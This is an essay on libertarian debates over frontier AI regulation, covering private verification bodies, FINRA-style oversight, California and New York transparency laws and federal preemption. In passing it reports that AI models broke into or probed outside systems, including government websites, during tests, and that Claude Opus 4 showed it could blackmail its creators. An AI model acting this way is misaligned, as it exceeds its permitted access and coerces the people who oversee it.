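4. The national-security agencies will get involved anyway once people can use AI models as weapons.

Ball leaves existential risk out of the exception. When Congressman Beyer asked why in the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball answered that alignment research had progressed further than many researchers in the field expected a decade ago. He also said that much useful knowledge is private. The owner of a chip factory will not let an AI agent share its data with competitors, so developers and their customers will keep limiting what each agent knows. Finally, he thinks greater intelligence brings very large but not unlimited practical gains. He makes an exception for biology, because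 an AI might design a weapon that could wipe out humanity.

The argument about private knowledge resembles Hayek's, and it is a good objection to the idea of a single all-knowing AI. It is weaker against an agent that steals such knowledge by breaking into other people's computers, and by that summer models had attacked real systems during tests. The exception for biology makes little difference to policy, since Ball supports strong biosecurity either way.

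His fourth reason is strategic. People who fear the state have reason to define its role before officials do. Ball explained part of his own fear in Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, a 2026 podcast interview. American law restricts the government from collecting private data directly, but agencies can often buy such data from commercial vendors and analyse it. Following one ordinary family used to take too much of an analyst's time. With AI agents, an agency could have the equivalent of tens of millions of analysts, and the cost would fall almost to zero. He compares government ownership of AI to a state that owns every bank and can see and control every payment.

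### Would the fourth reason persuade on its own?

The first three reasons depend on the danger being real, but the fourth requires only that officials believe in it. It could therefore persuade someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy, provided that officials will intervene even without a new law and that a narrow law would make them intervene less.

The federal restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 soon supported the first claim.

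The second claim is much less certain. Suppose a libertarian puts the chance of a state takeover of AI at 20 per cent and thinks a narrow law would reduce it to 15 per cent. The law is worth having if a takeover would be more than 20 times as bad as the law. But if the law helped officials expand their role and raised the chance to 21 per cent, it would be a mistake however bad a takeover would be. Ball says taking the lead on the issue gives sceptics "at least some fighting chance", but he offers no evidence that officials given a bounded role stay within it. Anthropic's experience is discouraging, since giving the government early access to its model did not stop the Commerce Department from acting against it.

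Taken alone, the fourth reason would justify helping to write almost any law that looked likely to pass, including the discrimination laws Ball opposes. He can fairly answer that a state monopoly on AI would be tyranny, which is far worse than the nuisance of a bad discrimination law. A follower of Rothbard would still refuse to help design a coercive scheme just because a worse one was coming. For libertarians who judge policies by their results, the argument is a good reason to prepare a narrow law, but whether they should pass it depends on how well it would constrain officials.

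### How Ball changed his mind

In 2024 Ball was a leading critic of SB 1047, though he promised to reconsider if the evidence of danger changed. By April 2025 he had his own proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). In it he argued that free societies have "a legitimate interest" in limiting catastrophic misuse of new capabilities. He thought policing harmful uses alone would not be enough.

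The change he explained most fully that year concerned lawsuits. In Hyperdimensional's *Putting private governance into action*, he wrote that a year earlier he would not have counted tort liability among the major risks to AI innovation. His research had since convinced him it was one of the most severe, especially for companies building AI agents. He therefore proposed private bodies that would check developers' safety and, in return, protect them from lawsuits.

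He then worked in the White House, where he was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. When he returned to the subject in 2026, he wanted the main role of private institutions to be standing between developers and the national-security agencies. He cited AI models' new cyber capabilities and the Department of War's fight with Anthropic. The fight, he said, showed how officials behave once they understand what frontier AI is.

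His general attitude to regulation changed less. In the Mounk interview, he said that markets and liability should come first, and that lawmakers should mostly wait for harms to emerge and then pass narrow laws against them. He still favors this approach, except for catastrophic misuse.

### Cowen and Hammond on how the state will react

Ball borrows his statement of the goal from Cowen. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), Cowen writes that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than he trusts the government under any administration. But he expects that if the federal government feels it has no say, it "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants sustainable methods of "perpetual interference" that do some good for safety and give governments some control, "and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

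Officials' feeling of control may not last through an emergency. If they discover during a cyberattack that their role is mostly ceremonial, they will probably use whatever broader powers they have. The interference would need to be useful enough to give them less reason to do so.

Cowen thought a version of this arrangement already existed. In a Free Press column that he excerpted on Marginal Revolution the same month, he described "off the books" regulation, in which AI companies kept security officials informed and avoided alarming them for fear of bringing on formal rules. He thought it had worked fairly well. He argued that Congress could not have done better in 2024 because few outsiders then worried about AI agents, so a law from that year would already be badly out of date. But he did not expect the arrangement to last, because someone would eventually demand a formal answer about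 what was allowed. In October he argued that AI could stay lightly regulated for now because later rules might become excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026). The two views are compatible, but he attached no specific policy to either.

Hammond's argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) is about the state as a whole. He was an anarchist as a teenager, but came to believe that a world without governments would soon produce new ones, because small territories would be open to conquest and merge. He thinks the size of a state depends partly on how much it costs to monitor people, including its own officials. He cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso showing that the US federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraph lines made it easier for politicians to keep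 track of distant officials.

AI will make monitoring far cheaper, but Hammond expects liberal governments to become weaker relative to society, because constitutional rights restrain them more than they restrain private organisations, and because companies will adopt AI faster. He predicts that governments will be tempted to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion" when they realise that AI threatens their sovereignty. He wants to preserve a balance in which the state can protect people and society can restrain the state. He cites Switzerland as a country that has succeeded at this and Afghanistan as one that has failed.

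If Hammond is right, libertarians cannot keep the state as it is just by opposing AI laws. The railways and telegraph made the American state larger, so his historical evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports his forecast of weaker governments. His remedy is broader than Ball's, because he wants governments to use AI throughout their own work and give up the functions it makes obsolete.

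### How private verification would work

Ball's proposed intermediary is a private body that checks developers' safety, which later bills call an independent verification organisation (IVO). He draws on "regulatory markets", an idea from Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which governments license private regulators and hold them responsible for results. In his 2025 newsletter version, the scheme works like this:

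1. A state legislature authorises the attorney general or a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants certification chooses a body, which checks whether it meets the standards and audits it every year.
4. A certified developer receives protection from lawsuits, unless it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
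5. The body can withdraw a developer's protection for breaking the standards. The state can withdraw a negligent body's licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection.

Ball's proposed safeguards include resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring for illicit requests, and government tests for national-security risks before release. His paper recommends regulating the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because developers update models almost weekly and legal definitions of a frontier model quickly go out of date. This gives the private body a wide remit, and Ball would let legislators add algorithmic bias to it if they also extended the legal protection. The scheme is therefore less firmly bounded than his 2026 essay implies.

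The newsletter version of the proposal would shield developers from all tort liability in the state, while the paper's version would shield them only from liability for customers' misuse. Under either version, if criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital could not sue the developer for ordinary carelessness.

This is hard to reconcile with Ball's third reason for regulation. If companies already bear too little of the cost of a catastrophe, a liability shield reduces their share further, so the audits must do more for safety than the lawsuits they replace. Ball thinks they would, because a company that alone has discovered an unlikely but terrible danger may now keep quiet so that it can later tell a court that nobody could have foreseen it. When a reader objected that a full exemption was too extreme, Ball suggested an alternative on Hyperdimensional that is much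 better suited to catastrophic risk. Above a certain size of harm, courts could merely presume that a certified developer had been careful, and victims could try to prove otherwise.

Voluntary certification may also miss the developers who most need checking. A start-up with $20 million has little reason to seek protection from a $1 billion lawsuit it could never pay. The Dispatch argued that developers will want this protection only while they cannot predict how courts will rule. If judges or legislators clarified AI liability law, fewer companies would see a reason to join.

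*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully shielding them. Virginia has ordered a study. California's SB 813, which offered a liability shield, failed in 2026. The federal FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire an IVO. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation and backed the California bill. In his 2025 newsletter, Ball disclosed the connection and said he had not drafted or reviewed any bill.

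### Is the tool aimed at the wrong point?

Kristian Stout accepts that misuse is a real risk but thinks IVOs are a poor way to reduce it. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), he argues that the danger comes from particular capabilities and who can use them, while an IVO evaluates a whole system and must do so again whenever it changes. He would rather help providers detect suspicious use and identify high-risk customers. One option is to check the identity of people who want the most sensitive capabilities, as banks do with new customers, though he admits this raises problems of its own.

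Stout's approach would leave most AI products alone, which should appeal to free-market readers. But finding out which models have the sensitive capabilities requires testing them. Identity checks also don't restrict access to a model that anyone can download. Another drawback for libertarians is that these checks involve monitoring millions of customers instead of a few companies. The two proposals overlap, because Ball's safeguards already include monitoring for illicit requests.

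Stout also doubts that the scheme is as private as it sounds. The verifiers need licences, access to confidential systems, and power to demand information and suspend certificates, so the state's enforcement apparatus remains, with intermediaries added. This is a fair description, though Ball has never claimed that the verifiers could work without the state. Finally, Stout worries that central oversight would slow the spread of AI defences against AI attacks. This objection is weak against voluntary certification, which lets companies release products without a certificate, but stronger against a rule that makes them wait for one.

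### Frazier on a FINRA for AI

By the summer of 2026, the best-known version of private oversight was a compulsory one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes how the idea of an AI equivalent spread from his April proposal to Google's policy framework in June, and then to Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In July the Trump administration was considering such a body, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

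Kevin Frazier, who had earlier treated estimates of doom as a distraction, later wrote that the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks of frontier models were "very much real". He also accepted much of the case for private expertise. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he notes that government has fewer experts than AI companies and moves too slowly, and that other countries might trust an independent evaluator more than an American agency.

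Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, objects that Congress cannot give a private body coercive power and then leave it unsupervised. He points out that if a company needs certification to release a model, a private body's refusal could cost billions of dollars. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), a federal appeals court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Close government supervision would satisfy the courts, but it would also bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that private regulation was meant to avoid.

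The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) makes a related objection to FINRA itself. It argues that people who exercise real executive power must be appointed through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation, and that FINRA's officials are not.

These objections matter much less for Ball's original plan, in which a developer can refuse certification and keep selling its product. Frazier himself says voluntary testing raises different constitutional questions from blocking a release. The Appointments Clause governs only federal officers, so it would not apply to a body that a state licensed for its own courts.

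However, Frazier's history of securities regulation bears on Ball's fourth reason. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, said the exchanges would lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door", in the hope of never using it. After the exchanges' self-policing fell short, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to approve and change their rules. The government's role did not stay small, but private firms still run the brokerage business ninety years later. Libertarians should not expect the state's role in AI to stay fixed either, though those who mainly fear a state monopoly might accept an outcome like the one in securities.

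Frazier would split the work among several private evaluators, each overseen by an agency that already works in its field. An evaluator for cyber risks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The evaluators would set standards, test and audit, while an agency would impose sanctions or at least review them promptly, so that courts can review the use of coercion. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal centre that tests AI models, would set minimum standards for all of them. But Frazier names no agency for the risk of losing control of AI, which fits neither field.

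### Lenient auditors and captured licences

LawAI's main criticism is that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Stout compares this to credit-rating agencies, which also take fees from the companies they rate. Suppose a verifier would lose a $5 million client by being strict, and losing its licence would cost it $100 million in future profits. Leniency is then more profitable if the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent. Because catastrophes are rare, investigations that begin only after a disaster would almost never make the chance that high.

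Ball's defence against this is the state's power to revoke the verifier's licence, either at a regular review or after serious harm. He imagines a verifier that quietly lets a developer skip an expensive security fix, after which hackers steal data from hundreds of millions of users. The verifier loses its licence, so even its honest clients lose their protection and have to find another verifier. This gives companies a reason to avoid verifiers known to be lax. But it could also make the state afraid to revoke the licence of a verifier that covered every leading developer, because doing so would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Random checks of the verifiers' work, with fines for bad audits, would be a more credible threat.

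LawAI would replace the verifiers with compulsory insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. As with other compulsory insurance, the insurer doesn't pay for losses above the policy limit, so it has no financial incentive to assess them accurately.

Regulatory capture is harder to prevent in AI than in finance. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might begin with only a handful. It therefore argues that members should not decide which companies the rules cover, and that federal review must have real force.

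Federal review of verifiers gives politicians a way to put pressure on developers. An official who wanted to punish a developer could threaten the licence of the verifier that had certified it, without issuing an order against the developer. Being able to switch to a competing verifier gives the developer some protection, but not if the same official licenses them all. A law meant to limit the state's role would therefore have to require officials to give reasons before revoking a licence, and let verifiers challenge the decision in court.

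## Transparency laws as common ground

Free-market writers and people who fear extinction from AI agree more often on transparency laws than on any other kind of regulation. These laws make AI companies publish safety plans, test results or incident reports. Private verifiers need such records because they can check a developer only against something it has written down.

Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo made the joint case in October 2024, about two weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Ball had opposed the bill and doubts that AI will kill everyone. Kokotajlo has put the chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity at 70 per cent. Their article in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), starts from the fact that a few large companies do most of the leading research and rarely publish it. Ball and Kokotajlo feared that a public which knew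 so little might pass clueless laws, or pass none when it needed one. They also worried that a company might build a world-changing system known only to itself and a few senior officials. They proposed four measures:

1. When a developer first sees a major new capability in a model, it tells the public that the capability exists, but not how it achieved it. A federal institute could make the announcement without naming the company.
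2. Developers publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
3. Developers publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They may redact secrets, and no regulator has to approve the argument.
4. The law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks, using the final text of SB 1047 as a starting point.

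Companies could adopt all four voluntarily, or a legislature could require them.

### What outsiders can do with the information

Disclosure leaves the design of a model to the company that understands it, so officials don't need the knowledge that Hayek thought no central body could hold. It also helps insurers, customers and courts. Suppose an insurer offers developers $100 million of cover. Half the developers are careful and have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a claim, while the careless half have a 5 per cent chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge everyone about $3 million. With reliable test results, it can charge the careful $1 million and the careless $5 million, which gives the careless a reason to improve. A hospital can use the same results to choose between two models, and a court can examine whether a developer did what it had promised.

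People who fear catastrophe want to know whether the danger is growing. Anthropic argues in *The need for transparency in frontier AI* that disclosure would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further regulation is warranted.

A libertarian can see part of a transparency law as an extension of fraud law, because it punishes a company that publishes a safety plan and then ignores it. But requiring the company to write a plan goes beyond ordinary fraud law.

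### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must tell the state about critical safety incidents and, when it releases the model, publish a report covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A developer that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company assesses catastrophic risk, what it does when a model crosses one of its thresholds, and how it protects the model's weights from theft.

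New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on companies above the same revenue line. The state began registering them in November 2026 and gave them until January 1 to sign up, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Illinois has enacted a law of the same type, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act:

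| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue line for a safety framework | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
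| Outside audits | None | None | Every six months |

Illinois also requires outside audits, and it shares New York's 72-hour deadline and its $3 million maximum for later violations.

California and New York did not adopt the boldest part of Ball and Kokotajlo's plan, public disclosure before a model's release. Developers publish their reports when they release a model, and their own staff may have used it for months by then. California receives summaries of the risks from this internal use, but the public doesn't see them. Neither state requires developers to publish the principles they train their models to follow.

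Free-market commentators disagreed about SB 53. Ball thought its drafters had respected technical reality and shown some restraint. The bill's revenue threshold also partly fits *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), in which Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan had argued that statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that SB 53 regulated how companies develop AI and might squeeze out start-ups. The objection is weak because the law's main duties begin at $500 million of revenue, although a start-up that trained a frontier model would still have to report on it. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Cato's Huddleston (2026) took a middle position. Huddleston would prefer narrow rules for specific applications, and compares predicting AI's path in 2026 to predicting the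 internet's in 1996. But if the country adopts an AI framework, Huddleston wants Congress to write it, not the states or the White House.

### The Great American AI Act

The federal draft would have applied the states' main requirements nationwide and added inspectors. Its $500 million threshold would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Those companies would have to review their frameworks every year and publish any important change within 30 days. Smaller developers would have to provide only model reports and incident reports, and those with revenue of $50 million or less would be exempt, which is more lenient than the state laws.

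Within a year of enactment, each large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) of the kind Ball had proposed. The IVO would see unredacted records and report every six months to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would license IVOs and could order extra audits after an incident. Its budget would be $100 million a year.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, largely favoured the draft. The Commerce Department had just cut off Anthropic's models without a published standard, and Cato thought a light, predictable law could help innovation by replacing that kind of discretion. Under the draft, companies could build risky models as long as they planned for the risks. If something went wrong, officials could use the paper trail to tell negligence from an accident nobody could have foreseen. Cato also thought private auditors would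 make it harder for officials to "cry wolf" about safety to block a company they disliked.

This reasoning works only if the law replaces officials' discretion, but Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft lists no limit on the export-control powers that Commerce had used.

Cato had reservations of its own. It feared that licensing the auditors would lead to regulatory capture. It objected to a clause that might force developers to give the maintainers of important open-source software free access to their models. Its greatest concern was that most of the regime, including the audits and the transparency rules, would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. (The sponsors' summary mentions a three-year limit only for the clause that preempts state laws.)

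The last complaint is surprising from a free-market institute, since Kevin Frazier had argued on Cato's website that AI rules should have expiry dates. But Cato has a point. The first audit would be due after a year and another every six months, so the law would produce at most five rounds before it lapsed. Few people would leave a good job to found an auditing firm whose market might disappear two years after its first report.

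Cato's description of the draft as making companies "show their work" also leaves out part of the auditors' job. They would check whether a company followed its framework and judge whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation compares these tasks to marking an essay, where a professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes a lot of work.

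The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill the sponsors introduced in July, separates the two tasks. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need only an annual check that they follow their own frameworks. An IVO would judge the quality of the framework only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. King supports the bill but points out that it would miss a company that spent $10 billion on a dangerous model before it had any revenue.

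### Compelled speech

Forcing a company to publish something is also coercion, and the First Amendment protects a right not to speak. The closest test so far concerns another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers of generative AI post summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and took its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, but that decision doesn't settle either claim.

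Courts generally let the state require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as a food's ingredients, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. They are more suspicious of laws that make a company give an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court covering California ruled on similar grounds against parts of two state laws. One required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children, and the other required social media companies to report how they treated categories such as hate speech.

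The compelled-speech objection is much stronger against safety frameworks than against incident reports. A developer that reports stolen model weights is stating a fact. A framework that explains how a product might contribute to mass deaths is closer to an opinion, and a developer who thinks such scenarios are science fiction could object to writing one. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring only test results and a description of the precautions a company actually takes, but outsiders would then learn less about what the company plans to do with a more dangerous model. Cato's assessment left the draft's effect on free expression for later work.

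### Paperwork that becomes permission

Free-market critics also fear that a duty to file reports will grow into a duty to obtain approval. The federal draft's history gives them some support. Seven weeks after the draft appeared, its successor, the FRONTIER Act, included two new powers, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A Commerce official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so companies could no longer decide their contents entirely for themselves. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

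California has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, despite earlier reports that the bill had failed, and AB 1405. The two laws set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two months later, a report commissioned by Newsom called for emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI trains its own more powerful successor. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) adds that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations from January.

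The disclosure laws may have made these steps easier by creating offices and definitions that later laws could use. But alarm in 2026 over cyberattacks and runaway AI would probably have led to similar proposals without those laws, and the Commerce Department did not need a transparency law to restrict Anthropic.

The FRONTIER Act's suspension power is also much more limited than the one officials had already used. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to give reasons and justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could challenge it in court. This would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A libertarian who expects intervention anyway could reasonably prefer this power to the vague ones in existing law, but calling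 the bill a transparency law would be misleading because it lets the government stop a model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed the bill as still in committee.

### Does disclosure restrain anyone?

Many safety advocates worry about the opposite, that a company can disclose a danger and carry on. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. He noted that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security it would need if human-level AI arrived by 2026, as its chief executive had predicted. Publishing a framework lets outsiders notice such a gap, but doesn't oblige the company to close it.

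A company can also change its promises, and under the federal draft it would only have to publish the new version. Hashim and colleagues quote an open statement in which critics accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises but lets them choose what to promise gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

SB 53's fines are small as well. The maximum for a violation is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every 26 minutes. The federal draft's daily fines could add up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year, which would matter even to a company of that size.

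Whistleblowers could reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the June draft had entitled employees who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay.

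There is little evidence that published frameworks have changed what developers do. Several of the largest companies published frameworks before any state required them, so the effect of the laws is hard to isolate. The clearest dispute over a framework came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and called the relevant wording ambiguous. The framework gave outsiders a standard they would otherwise have lacked, but OpenAI had written that standard and relied on its own interpretation of it.

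The events of September 2026 look more encouraging at first. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including government websites in OpenAI's case. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about such incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Regulators, and possibly the companies, therefore acted on information about the incidents.

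The state laws probably do not deserve the credit. Their definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, such as death or injury, unless a model deceives its developer to escape control. A test in which a model broke into a website but hurt nobody might not count. The federal draft dropped the requirement of actual harm, so it would probably have covered more such cases. OpenAI was also under pressure from a researcher's widely read resignation from Anthropic, Amodei's call for a slowdown and embarrassing news about its own agents. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite, OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised model tests poorly, but executives put the release schedule first. The evidence for the laws would be better if a developer had delayed a model because its published framework required it to, before anything had gone wrong.

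## The split over overriding state AI laws

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI while Congress passed none, so the largest developers now follow rules that three state legislatures wrote. Libertarians disagree about whether Congress should override these laws, because two of their commitments conflict. They want free trade between states, which favours one national rule or none, but they also want political power to be dispersed, which is a reason to let fifty states set their own rules so that people can compare them and, if necessary, move.

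### The case for one national rule

Thierer (2025) made the free-trade argument in testimony to a House subcommittee. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce so that states cannot put up barriers against one another, and he thinks state AI laws are becoming such barriers. He points out that Congress has already stopped states from regulating airline fares and from adding their own requirements for medical devices.

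The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that data does not naturally stop at state borders, so nearly all AI commerce is interstate. A developer cannot cheaply train one model for California and another for Nevada, and will usually follow the strictest rule everywhere. The foundation and Thierer fear that this lets California govern AI for the whole country.

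Supporters of preemption also argue that catastrophic risk is a national matter. Thierer says state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence of their federal counterparts. He would have Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more authority and money to oversee the safety of frontier models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* likewise assigns existential risk to Congress.

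They are probably right that a state agency knows little about which foreign groups are trying to build a biological weapon. That supports a federal rule, but it doesn't justify blocking state laws while Congress does nothing. The International Center for Law & Economics would rely on existing law in the meantime. After a catastrophe, that would mostly mean suing companies that could not pay the damages.

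To argue for waiting, the center cites a 2004 law that restricted new federal safety rules for commercial spaceflight, after which companies such as SpaceX grew quickly. But the law restricted only rules to protect people aboard the spacecraft. The government kept licensing launches to protect people on the ground, who had not agreed to any risk. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not have agreed to the risk either.

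The center's estimate is also a poor guide to what frontier AI laws would cost. The center cites a projection that the lack of a uniform privacy law costs the American economy between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, but privacy laws affect almost every business with customers. If five frontier developers each spent $20 million a year complying with each of three state laws, the total would be $300 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of the lower figure.

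### The case for leaving power with the states

In June 2025, The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* listed four Republicans as among the most ardent opponents of a ten-year ban on state AI laws. One was Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the best-known libertarian in the Senate, who told the newspaper he would support an amendment to remove the ban.

Jason Pye, founder of the libertarian policy group Exiled Policy, opposed overriding state AI laws in *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI*, published in RealClearMarkets. He accepts that state rules impose costs on businesses and that the country needs a national framework. But he thinks the states can show Congress what works, and that banning state rules is no substitute for the framework Congress has failed to write. He also worries about safety, citing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which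 had shown that it could blackmail its creators.

Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, wants more AI rules than most libertarians would accept. But in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he defends the states' power to regulate AI with an argument similar to Hayek's. He says independent bodies produce independent ideas and together cover ground that a single regulator would miss. He considers the cost of complying with state laws negligible for frontier companies. He still wants Congress to set minimum rules on existential safety and let states go further.

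Another argument is that Congress can correct a state's mistake by overriding its law, whereas states have no power to override a bad federal law. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of Vermont, which required labels on genetically modified food although most experts saw no extra danger in it. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a weaker federal rule that replaced it. By contrast, the 1962 drug law that Peltzman criticised still applies to the whole country.

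The case for preemption is stronger the more states can set national policy. If each state had a 2 per cent chance every year of passing a seriously harmful AI law, and any of the fifty could bind the whole country, the chance of at least one doing so would be 64 per cent a year. That would be a strong argument for preemption. But a developer could stop serving a small state such as Wyoming if it had to. If only the five largest states are too valuable to leave, the chance falls to about 10 per cent a year, and Congress can still intervene.

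### Laboratories whose fumes escape

The idea of states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. An article in Lawfare applies that condition to AI. A school policy on how pupils use chatbots meets the condition because it affects only that school and gives developers no reason to change their models.

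Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thinks laws that affect a model's design fail Brandeis's test. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Nicastro (2025) for the Reason magazine article *Strangling AI, One State at a Time*. His main example is a set of California rules on automated decisions that he says make companies re-engineer products they sell nationwide.

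Chilson is right that a state's frontier AI law affects people in other states who never voted for it. Having no law also affects them, because if a state lets a careless developer release a dangerous model, people everywhere are at risk. The spillover argument therefore supports making the decision nationally, but it doesn't show that the decision should be to leave developers alone.

Spillovers do not always make a state too strict. About 12 per cent of Americans live in California. Suppose a safety rule costs the country $100 million a year and prevents $300 million of expected damage, with both spread evenly across the population. Californians would pay $12 million and gain $36 million, so a legislature that cared only about them would still make the right choice. It would choose wrongly if the costs and benefits fell in different places. New York has few frontier developers, so it can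 protect its residents largely at the expense of companies elsewhere. California has most of them, which gives it a reason to be too lenient. Thierer's complaint about exported costs is therefore stronger against New York than against California, although free-market writers worry more about California.

Another reason frontier laws are poor experiments is that they have no control group. Economists can compare Tennessee and Kentucky if only Tennessee raises a tax. But when California makes OpenAI publish a safety framework, people in Texas use the same models, so nobody can compare the states to find out whether the framework made anyone safer.

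Congress did learn from the states, though mainly about drafting and politics. Bullock found that some transparency provisions in the Great American AI Act, the June 2026 federal draft, matched those in California's SB 53 almost word for word. The draft's outside audits expanded an idea from Illinois, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The states had also shown that legislatures could pass such rules and that companies could operate under them.

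That similarity also weakens the complaint about a patchwork. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the fear of conflicting laws was far from reality because state rules were increasingly working as a national standard. But this confirms the other free-market complaint, that a few states are making policy for everyone. Critics of state laws sometimes make both complaints at once.

### Crews's middle position

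Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute wants Congress to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. He welcomed President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as a step that Congress should reinforce. But in *Trump’s AI order* he warned that the order does "not so much deregulate AI as federalize it".

Crews worries about who will hold the new federal powers next. The order led Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones. Crews fears that a later administration could use such a standard to control the models' output. He also thinks federal agencies' own use of AI for surveillance and censorship may threaten liberty more than private AI or state rules do. He thinks the best federal law would mostly bar the federal government from regulating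 AI. He admits that a clean ban on state rules is probably out of reach, and prefers some bad state laws to a worse federal one because people can still cross a state border.

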